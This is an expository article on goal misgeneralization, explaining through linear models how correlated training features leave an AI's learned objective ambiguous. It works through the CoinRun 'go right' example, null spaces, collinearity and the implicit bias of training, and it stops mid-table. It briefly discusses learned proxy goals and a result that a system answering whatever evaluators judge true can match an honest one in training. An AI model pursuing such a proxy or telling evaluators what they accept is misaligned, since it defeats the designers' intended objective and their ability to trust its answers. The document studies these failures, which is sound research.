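# Linear models of objective ambiguity when training features are correlated

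## The problem and the linear model

A machine learning system can fit its training data perfectly and still learn the wrong objective. This can happen when two features always occur together in the training data and the designer cares about only one of them, because success at one is then indistinguishable from success at the other. The simplest setting for studying this problem is a linear model, in which the objective is a weighted sum of a few measured quantities. In this setting, one can work out exactly which objectives fit the data and which of those a training method will produce.

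The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin brings the only reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on as many as it needs. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward.

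In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was at a random reachable spot. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they ran to the right end of the level and generally went past the coin. In training, "reach the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, so nothing in the agents' experience favoured one goal over the other.

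The share of levels in which the agent gets the coin understates how complete this failure is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy of running and jumping rightward at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. In one test level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

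Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it stays capable in a new environment but earns low reward there because it acts as though it were optimizing a different reward from the one it was trained on. The training reward is the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to optimize is the behavioral objective. An agent that dies or gets stuck in the new environment has a capability failure instead.

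*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition to any learning system and added the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. It also distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where the designer's feedback is wrong. In CoinRun the feedback was right throughout, but there was too little of it to single out one goal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent from another research team had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When Shah and colleagues swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was repeatedly penalised, although its inputs included its past reward.

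Neither definition requires an explicit goal somewhere inside the agent. An observer infers the objective from behaviour, and can infer it only as specifically as the tests allow. "Go right" fits what the CoinRun agent did, but so does "go to the wall", since the wall was always at the right end. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by building levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

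### The objective as a weighted sum

Let x be what the learner evaluates, here one complete run through a level. A *feature* is a number that describes x, and the *feature vector* φ(x) lists all the features. Two are enough for CoinRun. φ₁ is 1 if the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ is 1 if it reached the right end and 0 otherwise. Reaching the coin is the *intended feature* (also called invariant, stable or core), the one the designer wants the objective to depend on. Reaching the right end is the *spurious feature*, which is correlated with the intended feature in training but may not be later.

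A linear objective gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x)

The operation on the left multiplies matching entries and sums the results. It is called the *inner product*, and the vector w holds the *objective weights*. Langosco and colleagues set the reward for the coin at 10, but the unit makes no difference, so we use 1. Four possible objectives compare as follows.

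| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Training run that succeeds, φ = (1, 1) | Coin moved, agent runs past it to the end, φ = (0, 1) | Coin moved, agent takes it mid-level, φ = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| (3, −2) | 1 | −2 | 3 |

A training run that fails has φ = (0, 0), and every objective scores it 0. All four rows therefore match the reward on all training data. They differ only in the last two columns, which show *decoupled inputs*, where one feature is present without the other. During training the two features are *collinear*, meaning one is an exact linear combination of the other (here, a copy).

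The top row is the designer's objective and the row below it is "go right". The other rows have no good English name, and there are infinitely many like them. The linear model allows a continuum of objectives, whereas people usually describe CoinRun as a choice between two goals. The continuum includes equal mixtures of those goals and objectives like (3, −2), which penalize reaching the right end.

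Rewards of this form have long been used in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from economics in which a firm's reward is its output plus its remaining capital minus its new investment, so w = (1, 1, −1). The data in that example contain enough independent variation to determine the weights exactly, unlike the CoinRun training levels.

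### Training signals and training methods

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs match the training signal. There are three kinds of training signal.

When the training target is a number, such as a reward r, the usual loss is the *squared loss*, (w·φ(x) − r)². All four objectives in the table have a squared loss of exactly zero on every training run.

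The target may be a class label y, equal to +1 or −1. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. In the simplest version, the animal's shape is the intended feature and equals y. The background is the spurious feature and equals +c or −c, where c is its scale relative to the shape feature. The background has the same sign as the label in a fraction p of the examples, the *majority group*, and the opposite sign in the rest, the *minority group*.

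The *margin* of an example is m = y(w·φ(x)), which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The *logistic loss* is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). It is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it never reaches zero. If some weight vector classifies every example correctly, multiplying it by ten lowers the loss, so no weight vector minimizes the loss.

The signal may also be a *pairwise comparison*, a judgement that output A is better than output B. Developers often train language models this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers A to B is σ(r_A − r_B). Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. With a linear reward the difference is w·(φ(A) − φ(B)),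 so a comparison works like a class label attached to the difference between two feature vectors. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Comparing two successful CoinRun training runs gives no information about w, since their features are identical and the difference is (0, 0).

When a reward function is learned from preference comparisons, it can depend on the spurious feature. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls this reward misidentification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization, where the true reward is present throughout training.

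The usual way to minimise a loss L is *gradient descent*. It starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. For the squared loss on a single example, the step is −2η(w·φ(x) − r)φ(x), which is a multiple of that example's feature vector.

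*Regularisation* adds a penalty to the loss, most often on the size of the weights, measured here by their *Euclidean length*, ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂²). *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026), for instance, minimises the average logistic loss plus τ‖w‖², where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The four objectives in the table have lengths 1, 1, 0.71 and 3.61. A penalty on length therefore ranks objectives that are indistinguishable on the training data, and the ranking does not depend on what the features mean.

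### Fit and selection

The two main questions are which weights fit the training data and which of those weights training selects. More generally, Shah and colleagues say that misgeneralization becomes possible when two settings of a model's parameters both do well in training but differ at test time. Which setting training produces depends on chance and on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others.

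The questions are worth keeping apart because they call for different remedies. New data change which weights fit. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In the linear model, such levels give runs like (0, 1) and (1, 0), and of the four objectives in the table, only the objective (1, 0) gives the correct reward on both. Armstrong and colleagues needed even less. Their proprietary algorithm used unlabelled images from the new levels to form two candidate reward functions, and a person picked the right one by choosing between two pictures. With that single bit of information and some further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

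The linear example makes this look a little too easy, because it assumes an exact fit, whereas real training stops when the result is good enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that a policy can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still count as approximately optimal in training, if the share of levels that tell the two goals apart is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates.

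Sometimes nobody can supply the missing examples. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that answer questions about facts their developers cannot observe. It proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. A system that gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge true can do just as well in training.

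Differences between objectives that fit the training data do not always matter. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes harmless differences, such as doubling every reward, which leaves behaviour unchanged, from those that show up once the environment changes. The right choice of environments can eliminate the second kind, which includes the difference between "reach the coin" and "go right".

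The remaining question is which objective training selects. Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for goal misgeneralization: training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that tracks the reward in training but diverges from it later. Almost every realistic task meets both, so in their view the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, and they expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the real goal. "Easier to learn" is hard to define in advance for a deep network. For a linear model one can calculate it, and the answer is not always obvious. Nagarajan and colleagues show that standard training can put weight on the background even when the animal's shape alone classifies every example correctly.

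### What a linear model can stand for

The two-weight model is much simpler than a real CoinRun agent, but most neural networks end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the input into a long list of numbers, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. If we hold the earlier layers fixed, training the last layer is exactly the linear problem above, with those numbers as φ(x).

Reward models for language models commonly have this form, with a small linear head that maps the network's final internal state to a score. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results from a linear head on a frozen vision-language model, which closely matches the linear setting. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural propriety, uses the same formula for the score but updates the whole network during training. The features therefore change while the head's weights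 are adjusting to them, so linear theory describes at best part of what happens.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested how much of the problem lies in the last layer. It used Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which land birds mostly appear on land backgrounds and water birds on water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern. A network trained on data with this degree of correlation scored 73.8% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final sum. Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced dataset, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, corrected much of this.

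Later work has qualified the result. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) traces the gains mainly to better group balance in the retraining data, and finds no improvement when that balance is the same as in the original training set. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines the method on medical data and concludes that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

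A linear model can also summarise behaviour without describing any particular layer. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) predicted the preferences of 298 maze-running agents by treating an object's value as linear in its colour and shape. They caution that this approach suits objects with separable attributes and may fail where goals have a less tidy structure.

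All of this assumes that the features already exist. Nagarajan and colleagues explicitly assume that the input is already divided into its intended and spurious parts. A CoinRun agent gets pixels, and no entry in its input reads "coin reached". A linear model can show how weight divides between φ₁ and φ₂ once both are available, but not whether a network would ever learn to compute φ₁. Negative results from linear models therefore carry over to deep networks better than positive ones. If training relies on the spurious feature even when the intended one is available, having to discover the intended one first is unlikely to help. A proof that a linear learner ignores the spurious feature gives much less reason to expect that a deep network will ignore it.

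## What the training data determine about the weights

Each training example with a numerical target puts one equation on the weights. Stack the n feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ, and suppose that the targets come without noise from the designer's own weights, w*. The targets are then Φw*, and a weight vector w fits all of them exactly when Φw = Φw*. Moving everything to one side gives Φ(w − w*) = 0, so the weight vectors that fit are

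w = w* + v, for every v with Φv = 0.

The vectors v with Φv = 0 make up the *null space* of Φ, the directions in which the weights can move without changing any training prediction. If the only such vector is zero, the data determine w* completely. Otherwise the weights that fit the data form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional space that passes through w*, and the data do not determine where on it w* lies.

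A CoinRun training run has φ = (1, 1) or (0, 0). Failed runs put no condition on v, and successful ones require v₁ + v₂ = 0, so the null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1). With w* = (1, 0), the fitting weights are (1 + t, −t) for any number t. Setting t = −1 gives "go right", (0, 1). Setting t = −½ gives the equal mixture (½, ½), and t = 2 gives (3, −2). The value that any of these objectives gives to a run is

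w·φ = φ₁ + t(φ₁ − φ₂).

In training, φ₁ = φ₂, so t has no effect. Once the coin moves, a run that passes the coin and reaches the right end has value −t, and a run that collects the coin mid-level has value 1 + t. Since t can be any number, the objectives that fit the training data can disagree about these runs by any amount.

A feature that never appears in training also creates a null direction. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer writes a linear reward for crossing grass and dirt on the way to a target. The training map contains no lava, so every weight on lava leads to the same training behaviour. In another version, the robot has two sensors with three features each, and both sensors identify the terrain correctly in training. Weight can then move from one sensor's "target" feature to the other's without changing training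 behaviour, just as it can between the coin and the right end. At test time, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass.

Relations among three or more features are harder to spot. *Lecture 17*, a set of course notes on regression (Shalizi, 2015), gives an example in which two features vary independently and a third is their average. Each of the two has a correlation of only about 0.71 with the average, yet the three are exactly collinear. Someone who looked only for correlations near 1 between the intended feature and each other feature would miss this.

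### Inputs whose value the data fix

Even when the training data don't determine the weights, some new inputs get the same value from every weight vector that fits the data. Statisticians call such a value *estimable*. *Estimability Tools for Package Developers* (Lenth, 2015) gives the standard test. The data determine the value at a new input if and only if its feature vector lies in the *row space* of Φ, the set of all weighted sums of the training feature vectors. Equivalently, the new feature vector's inner product with every vector in the null space of Φ must be zero.

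Suppose φ(x) lies in the row space, so φ(x) = a₁φ(x₁) + … + aₙφ(xₙ). Then every fitting w gives x the same value, a₁r₁ + … + aₙrₙ, where the r's are the training targets. If φ(x) lies outside the row space, some null vector v has v·φ(x) ≠ 0. Adding multiples of v to the weights can then give x any value while still fitting the training data perfectly.

Each null vector corresponds to a linear relation that the features obey in every training example, such as φ₁ − φ₂ = 0. The data determine the value of a new input exactly when that input obeys all of these relations.

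Lenth illustrates this with nine observations and four predictors, two of which are exact combinations of the other two and a constant. Fitting the model twice, with the predictors entered in opposite orders, produced very different weights. One fit gave the first two predictors weights of 3 and 0 and left out the last two. The other left out the first two and gave the last two weights of 3 and 6. Of six new inputs, three satisfied both relations among the training predictors, and the two fits made the same predictions for these (14, 23 and 5). For each of the other three, the fits made different predictions: 23 and 47, 5 and −19, and 8 and 14.

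The test needs only the features, so for a linear model with known features, a developer could check before training whether the data will determine the value of a particular deployment input. The fitted weights cannot replace this test. Lenth warns that a missing coefficient in such a fit only reflects a constraint the software added to return a single answer.

Deleting one of the collinear features hides the ambiguity without resolving it. When Lenth dropped the fourth predictor, two more of the six inputs passed the test without any new data, because the smaller model sets the missing weight to zero. If we delete φ₁ in CoinRun, exactly one weight fits the data, its error is zero, and the objective is "go right". Sundberg (2002) writes in *Collinearity* that leaving out a perfect confounder can only increase the risk of misinterpretation.

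An agent's choices depend on differences in value, and the data may fix a difference without fixing either value. Gilmour (2020), in *Theory of Linear Models*, gives a simple example in which each outcome is a baseline plus the effect of one of two treatments. The difference between the two effects can be estimated, but neither effect can be estimated by itself, because any part of it could belong to the baseline instead. Similarly, suppose the CoinRun objective also had a weight on time taken, and that time varied freely among successful training runs. Two runs that both miss the coin and reach the right end would differ only in time. Every objective that fits the data would rank them the same way, but different objectives could assign different values to each run.

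Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed an agent that takes the open directions into account. It treats rewards that would have produced the same training behaviour as equally likely, draws a sample of them, and picks the route whose worst-case reward across the sample is highest. In the two-sensor version, it heads for the target that both sensors recognise, which fits the relation seen in training. However, it avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, such as the paper's example of a giant pot of gold.

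### More data and different data

A null space can exist because there are too few examples. With 1,000 features and 100 examples, it has at least 900 dimensions, whatever the features are. If the features vary freely, each further example removes one dimension from it, and 1,000 examples are enough to determine the weights.

More examples do not help when the training distribution itself lies in a subspace. A million extra CoinRun levels with the coin at the right end would only add rows equal to (1, 1) or (0, 0), leaving the null space unchanged. Sundberg describes measuring instruments such as spectrophotometers, which may record 1,000 wavelengths for a limited number of chemical samples, forcing exact collinearity. Enough extra samples would remove the exact collinearity, but many near-collinearities would remain because only a few sources of variation produce the whole spectrum.

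Testing on held-out data (examples kept out of training) can expose a shortage of examples, but not a subspace of weights that the training data leave undetermined, because held-out examples from the same distribution satisfy the same relations. Sundberg's example is a set of toxic compounds that occur in nature in roughly constant proportions. A model fitted to natural samples may predict the toxicity of new samples well and still be wrong about which compound causes the harm, an error that appears only when the proportions change.

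*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the spurious feature improves predictions in training. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had used to mark suspicious ones. The doctors may have used information that was not in the image, in which case the most accurate predictor would also use the ink. In CoinRun, by contrast, the intended weights already have zero error, so using the right end would not reduce the error.

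D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by repeatedly training deep-learning systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, varying only incidental choices such as the random seed. The predictors for each task performed similarly on held-out data but differently on tests designed to probe particular behaviours. These differences are good evidence of underspecification, because a conflict between the training data and the intended task should have given all the predictors roughly the same defects. D'Amour and colleagues describe the choice among equivalent predictors as arbitrary. That description fits linear models less well, because a training method can produce the same solution every time, such as the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

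One noise-free decoupled example settles the two-feature case. Suppose training includes a run with φ = (0, 1) and a reward of 0. The fitting objectives give that run a value of −t, so t = 0 and only (1, 0) remains. Any run with φ₁ ≠ φ₂ would also work, since φ₁ + t(φ₁ − φ₂) equals the true reward φ₁ only when t = 0. Gilmour's version is a regression line through points that all share the same x, where the slope is undetermined until the data include a point with a different x. With k null directions, it takes k such examples, each breaking a relation that the others leave intact.

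This result depends on exact rewards and an exact fit. If the reward for the decoupled run has noise with standard deviation σ, the run determines the weight on the right end only to within about σ. With m such runs, the error falls to σ/√m. Real training also tolerates some shortfall, and a single exception may fall within it.

### Labels and comparisons

A class label gives less information than a numerical target because it constrains only the sign of the score, requiring y(w·φ(x)) > 0. If judges always prefer the better output, a preference for A over B requires w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0. Each inequality restricts w to one side of a hyperplane through the origin. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a *cone*, meaning that the set contains every positive multiple of each of its members.

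In CoinRun, comparing a successful training run with a failed one gives w₁ + w₂ > 0. This leaves half the plane, including vectors such as (−1, 5) that the numerical reward would have excluded by restricting the weights to a line. If a judge also compares two decoupled runs and prefers taking the coin mid-level to running past it, this adds w₁ > w₂, which rules out both "go right" and the equal mixture. The remaining region is w₁ > |w₂|, a quarter of the plane centred on the direction (1, 0), which still contains (3, −2) and (1, 0.9). Combined with the numerical training reward, an exact reward for either decoupled run would have left only one point.

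Some of this remaining ambiguity is harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* removes this harmless part by shifting and rescaling every non-constant reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The state rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) then count as the same function.

The ratio of the weights affects choices between uncertain outcomes, even among objectives in the region w₁ > |w₂|, which all rank any run that gets the coin above any run that doesn't. Suppose that one route gives a 60% chance of the coin and always ends at the right, while another gives a 50% chance and never ends there. The designer prefers the first route. The objective (3, −2) gives it an expected value of 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, against 1.5 for the second, and so ranks the second higher. A comparison between these routes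 would rule that objective out by requiring w₂ > −0.1w₁. Closer comparisons narrow the cone further, but no finite number of strict preferences reduces it to a single direction.

Observing an agent that always acts optimally also produces inequalities, because the action it chooses in each state must be at least as good as every alternative. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, write this condition as w·(Φₐ − Φ_b) ≥ 0, where Φₐ and Φ_b are the expected discounted feature totals after the chosen action a and an alternative b. The inequality allows ties, so w = 0 always satisfies it. An agent with zero reward is indifferent between all actions and might do anything, so fitting the observed behaviour does not make a reward function safe to optimise. Brown and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which every policy that is optimal for the agent's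 reward must also be optimal for the human's.

Well-chosen environments rule out the other candidate reward functions, but never the zero reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically if the experimenter can choose them freely.

Inconsistent judgements can be more informative than consistent ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of judges who prefer A depends on the size of the difference in reward as well as its sign. If 73% of a large number of judges prefer A, the difference is about 1, which gives an equation for the weights and fixes their scale. Similarly, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that when agents choose their actions with some randomness, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently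 different environments, determine the reward up to a constant.

Frequencies don't remove null directions, however. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons can identify the weights only in directions that affect differences in reward. If every comparison is between a successful and a failed CoinRun training run, a billion judgements will determine w₁ + w₂ very precisely but leave w₁ − w₂ undetermined. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, therefore measure the error in learned weights only in the directions that the compared pairs test.

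### Nearly collinear features

Real features are rarely exact copies. Suppose both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of α. Their covariance matrix has 1s on the diagonal and α elsewhere. Its *eigenvectors* are the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the matching *eigenvalues*, 1 + α and 1 − α, are the variances of the features along those directions. When α = 1, the second eigenvalue is zero and (1, −1) is a null direction, as in CoinRun. When α is slightly below 1, the data constrain the weights along that direction, but only weakly.

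How weakly depends on the noise in the targets. If the noise has variance σ², then least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error, estimates the weights from n examples with the following variances:

variance of w₁ + w₂ = 2σ² / (n(1 + α))

variance of w₁ − w₂ = 2σ² / (n(1 − α))

The variance of the estimated difference between the weights is (1 + α)/(1 − α) times the variance of their estimated sum. At α = 0.99, estimating the difference as precisely as the sum therefore takes 199 times as many examples. With σ = 1 and 100 examples, the standard error is 0.10 for the sum and 1.41 for the difference. The objectives (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum, and their differences are 1 and −1, so 100 examples are barely enough to distinguish them. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.10 takes 19,900 examples.

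If each feature is +1 or −1 equally often, 199 is the ratio of examples where the features agree to decoupled examples, where they disagree. At a correlation of 0.99, 99.5% of examples agree and 0.5% do not. Examples where the features agree provide information only about the sum of the weights, and decoupled examples only about the difference. The *variance inflation factor*, 1/(1 − α²) for two features, is the variance of a single estimated weight divided by the variance it would have if the features were uncorrelated.

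| Correlation α | Decoupled examples, if features are ±1 | Examples needed for w₁ − w₂, relative to w₁ + w₂ | Variance inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 19 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 199 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.05% | 1,999 | 500.3 |
| 1 | none | no number is enough | infinite |

Analysts often treat an inflation factor above 10 as serious, which for two features means a correlation above about 0.95. Shalizi calls the threshold folklore and could not find its origin. Salmerón Gómez, García García and Rodríguez Sánchez (2024), in *Enlarging of the sample to address multicollinearity*, trace it to a 1970 paper by Marquardt. The threshold does not account for sample size, even though an inflation factor of 50 is a serious problem with 100 examples and a minor one with ten million.

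The econometrician Arthur Goldberger made fun of the attention that textbooks give to collinearity. In a passage that Giles (2011) quotes on his econometrics blog, Goldberger calls small sample size a "closely analogous" problem, suggests that it gets less attention because it lacks an impressive name, and proposes "micronumerosity". The analogy holds for near-collinearity because the variance of a single weight is σ²/(n(1 − α²)), so a larger n makes up for a smaller 1 − α². It fails at α = 1, where no value of n is large enough.

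Salmerón Gómez and colleagues object to the advice to collect more data. They took 17 years of figures on mortgage debt, consumption and income, for which the variance inflation factor was about 263, and copied them until they had 136 observations. The estimated weight on consumption stayed at −2.34 and its standard error fell from 3.34 to 1.08, but the variance inflation factor did not change. When they then altered the consumption and income figures by 1%, the weight on consumption moved to 0.03.

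The copying part of this demonstration proves little, because copies contain no new information and the smaller standard error is therefore an illusion. Independent observations would have reduced the real error. The 1% change points to the more serious problem of error in the features themselves. At α = 0.99, the difference φ₁ − φ₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.14. If each feature is measured with an independent error of standard deviation 0.1, the difference between the errors has the same standard deviation. With w* = (1, 0) and unlimited data, least squares on these measurements converges to weights of about (0.75, 0.25), so collecting more data of the same quality does not reduce the weight of 0.25 on the spurious feature.

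## Which of the fitting weight vectors training selects

When two features are exactly collinear, a line of weight vectors fits the data equally well, and training selects one of them. Suppose the target is the intended feature φ₁, and the spurious feature is φ₂ = cφ₁ on every training example. Every training feature vector is then a multiple of (1, c), so a weight vector fits the data if w₁ + cw₂ = 1, and the null direction is (c, −1). CoinRun is the case c = 1.

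### Gradient descent on squared loss

A gradient step on the squared loss is a multiple of an example's feature vector, so here every step is a multiple of (1, c). The null direction is perpendicular to (1, c), so no step moves the weights along it, and cw₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value throughout training.

If training starts from zero weights, that value is 0 and w₂ = cw₁ throughout. Combining this with w₁ + cw₂ = 1 gives

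w = (1, c)/(1 + c²).

At c = 1, the result is (½, ½), an equal mixture of "reach the coin" and "go right". With one successful run, a reward of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.2), then (0.32, 0.32), then (0.392, 0.392), and continue towards (½, ½). Both weights always get the same correction because both features have the same value.

The result is also the minimum-norm solution. Every other fitting vector equals this one plus a multiple of the null direction, which is at right angles to it, so every other fitting vector is longer.

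*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for any number of features, if gradient descent on the squared loss reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one closest to its starting weights. This holds for any step size, and also when each step uses a random subset of the examples. It also holds with momentum (reusing part of earlier steps) if training starts from zero.

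### Scale and redundancy

At c = 3, the formula gives w = (0.1, 0.3). On a training example with features (1, 3), the intended feature supplies 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 of the score and the spurious feature supplies 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If the spurious feature changes sign, the features become (1, −3) and the score drops from 1 to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, although the correct score is still 1.

If the spurious feature is c times as large as the intended feature, the intended feature supplies 1/(1 + c²) of the score and the spurious feature supplies c²/(1 + c²). The c is squared because scale affects the score twice. A feature three times as large has a gradient three times as large, so training gives it three times the weight, and the model then multiplies that weight by the larger feature. Flipping the sign of the spurious feature changes the score to (1 − c²)/(1 + c²), which is negative whenever c exceeds 1.

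At c = 3, the designer's objective (1, 0) has length 1 and the purely spurious objective (0, ⅓) has length 0.333. The shortest fitting vector has length 0.316, so it is nearly the purely spurious objective.

Several small spurious features can have the same effect as one large one. Suppose that k spurious features all equal the intended feature in training. The minimum-norm solution then gives each of the k + 1 features a weight of 1/(k + 1). In CoinRun, the coin coincided with both the right end and the wall next to it, so if a model had one feature for each of the three, the coin would get a weight of 1/3. With nine spurious copies, the intended feature would get a weight of 1/10, the same as with one spurious feature of scale 3, and flipping all nine would again give a score of −0.8. Flipping only one would lower the score to 0.8, so several small spurious features do less damage than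 one large one if they stop matching the intended feature one at a time.

With spurious features of scales c₁ to c_k, the two effects combine to give the intended feature a share of 1/(1 + c₁² + … + c_k²). Redundancy can also help the designer. If m features carry the intended information and k carry the spurious information, all at unit scale, the intended features' combined share is m/(m + k).

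### Starting weights, weight decay and priors

Most models start with nonzero weights, and their final weights are the minimum-norm solution plus any null-space component of the starting weights. At c = 1, a start at (0.8, −0.4) leads to (1.1, −0.1), since training brings the sum of the weights to 1 and leaves their difference at 1.2. A model that starts at (1, 0) or (0, 1) stays there because its error is already zero.

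Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the untested directions a *frozen subspace*. They study a linear "student" network that learns from examples generated by a "teacher" with random weights. Along each direction, the effect of the student's starting weights decays exponentially at a rate proportional to the input variance in that direction, so it never decays where the variance is zero. Each frozen direction adds an error equal to the variance of the teacher's weights plus the variance of the student's starting weights. If the two variances are equal, starting at zero would halve that error, leaving the half that comes from not knowing the teacher's weights.

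*Weight decay*, a penalty of τ‖w‖² on the weights, removes the frozen component. It multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ητ at each step, where η is the step size, and the data loss has no gradient along the null direction to offset this shrinkage. Krogh and Hertz (1991) prove in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* that weight decay in a linear network suppresses irrelevant components of the weights by choosing the smallest vector that solves the problem. The shrinkage can be slow; with η = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, the null component takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

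Weight decay does not favour the intended feature. For one example with features (1, c) and a target of 1, it gives w = (1, c)/(1 + c² + τ), which is slightly shorter than the solution without decay but has the same ratio between the weights. It also removes the influence of the starting weights, whether helpful or harmful. The model that would have ended at (1.1, −0.1) without decay drifts towards (½, ½).

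A Bayesian learner keeps a distribution over the fitting weight vectors instead of selecting one. Suppose its prior on each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Exact data with c = 1 establish that w₁ + w₂ = 1 but leave the uncertainty along the null direction unchanged. The learner's best estimate is the minimum-norm solution, (½, ½). For a run that misses the coin and reaches the right end, it predicts a value of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. At c = 3, the learner and the minimum-norm solution both predict −0.8 for the flipped example, but the learner also gives a standard deviation of 1.9, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that the score should be positive.

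If the starting weights come from the prior distribution and gradient descent fits the data exactly, the final weights are a random draw from this posterior. Repeated runs with different seeds therefore reveal the ambiguity, which is the idea behind the tests that D'Amour and colleagues ran on deep networks. With enough weight decay, all runs of the linear model end at the same weights even though the data are no more informative, so their agreement is poor evidence that the data determine the objective.

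### Other ways to measure the size of the weights

The size of a weight vector can also be measured by the sum of its absolute weights, the ℓ1 norm, instead of by Euclidean length. Fitting the data with the intended feature alone takes a weight of 1, while the spurious feature alone takes 1/c. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm therefore puts all the weight on the spurious feature when c is above 1, even at c = 1.01, and all of it on the intended feature when c is below 1. At c = 1, every fitting split between non-negative weights has the same sum, so minimizing the norm does not determine the split.

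A third measure is the largest absolute weight, the ℓ∞ norm. Minimizing it gives both features the same weight, 1/(1 + c). The intended feature then supplies 1/(1 + c) of the score and the spurious feature c/(1 + c), so the ratio of the spurious contribution to the intended one is c, rather than the c² that results from minimizing the ℓ2 norm.

| What the rule minimises | Weights | Intended share, c = ½ | c = 1 | c = 3 | Score after a flip, c = 3 |
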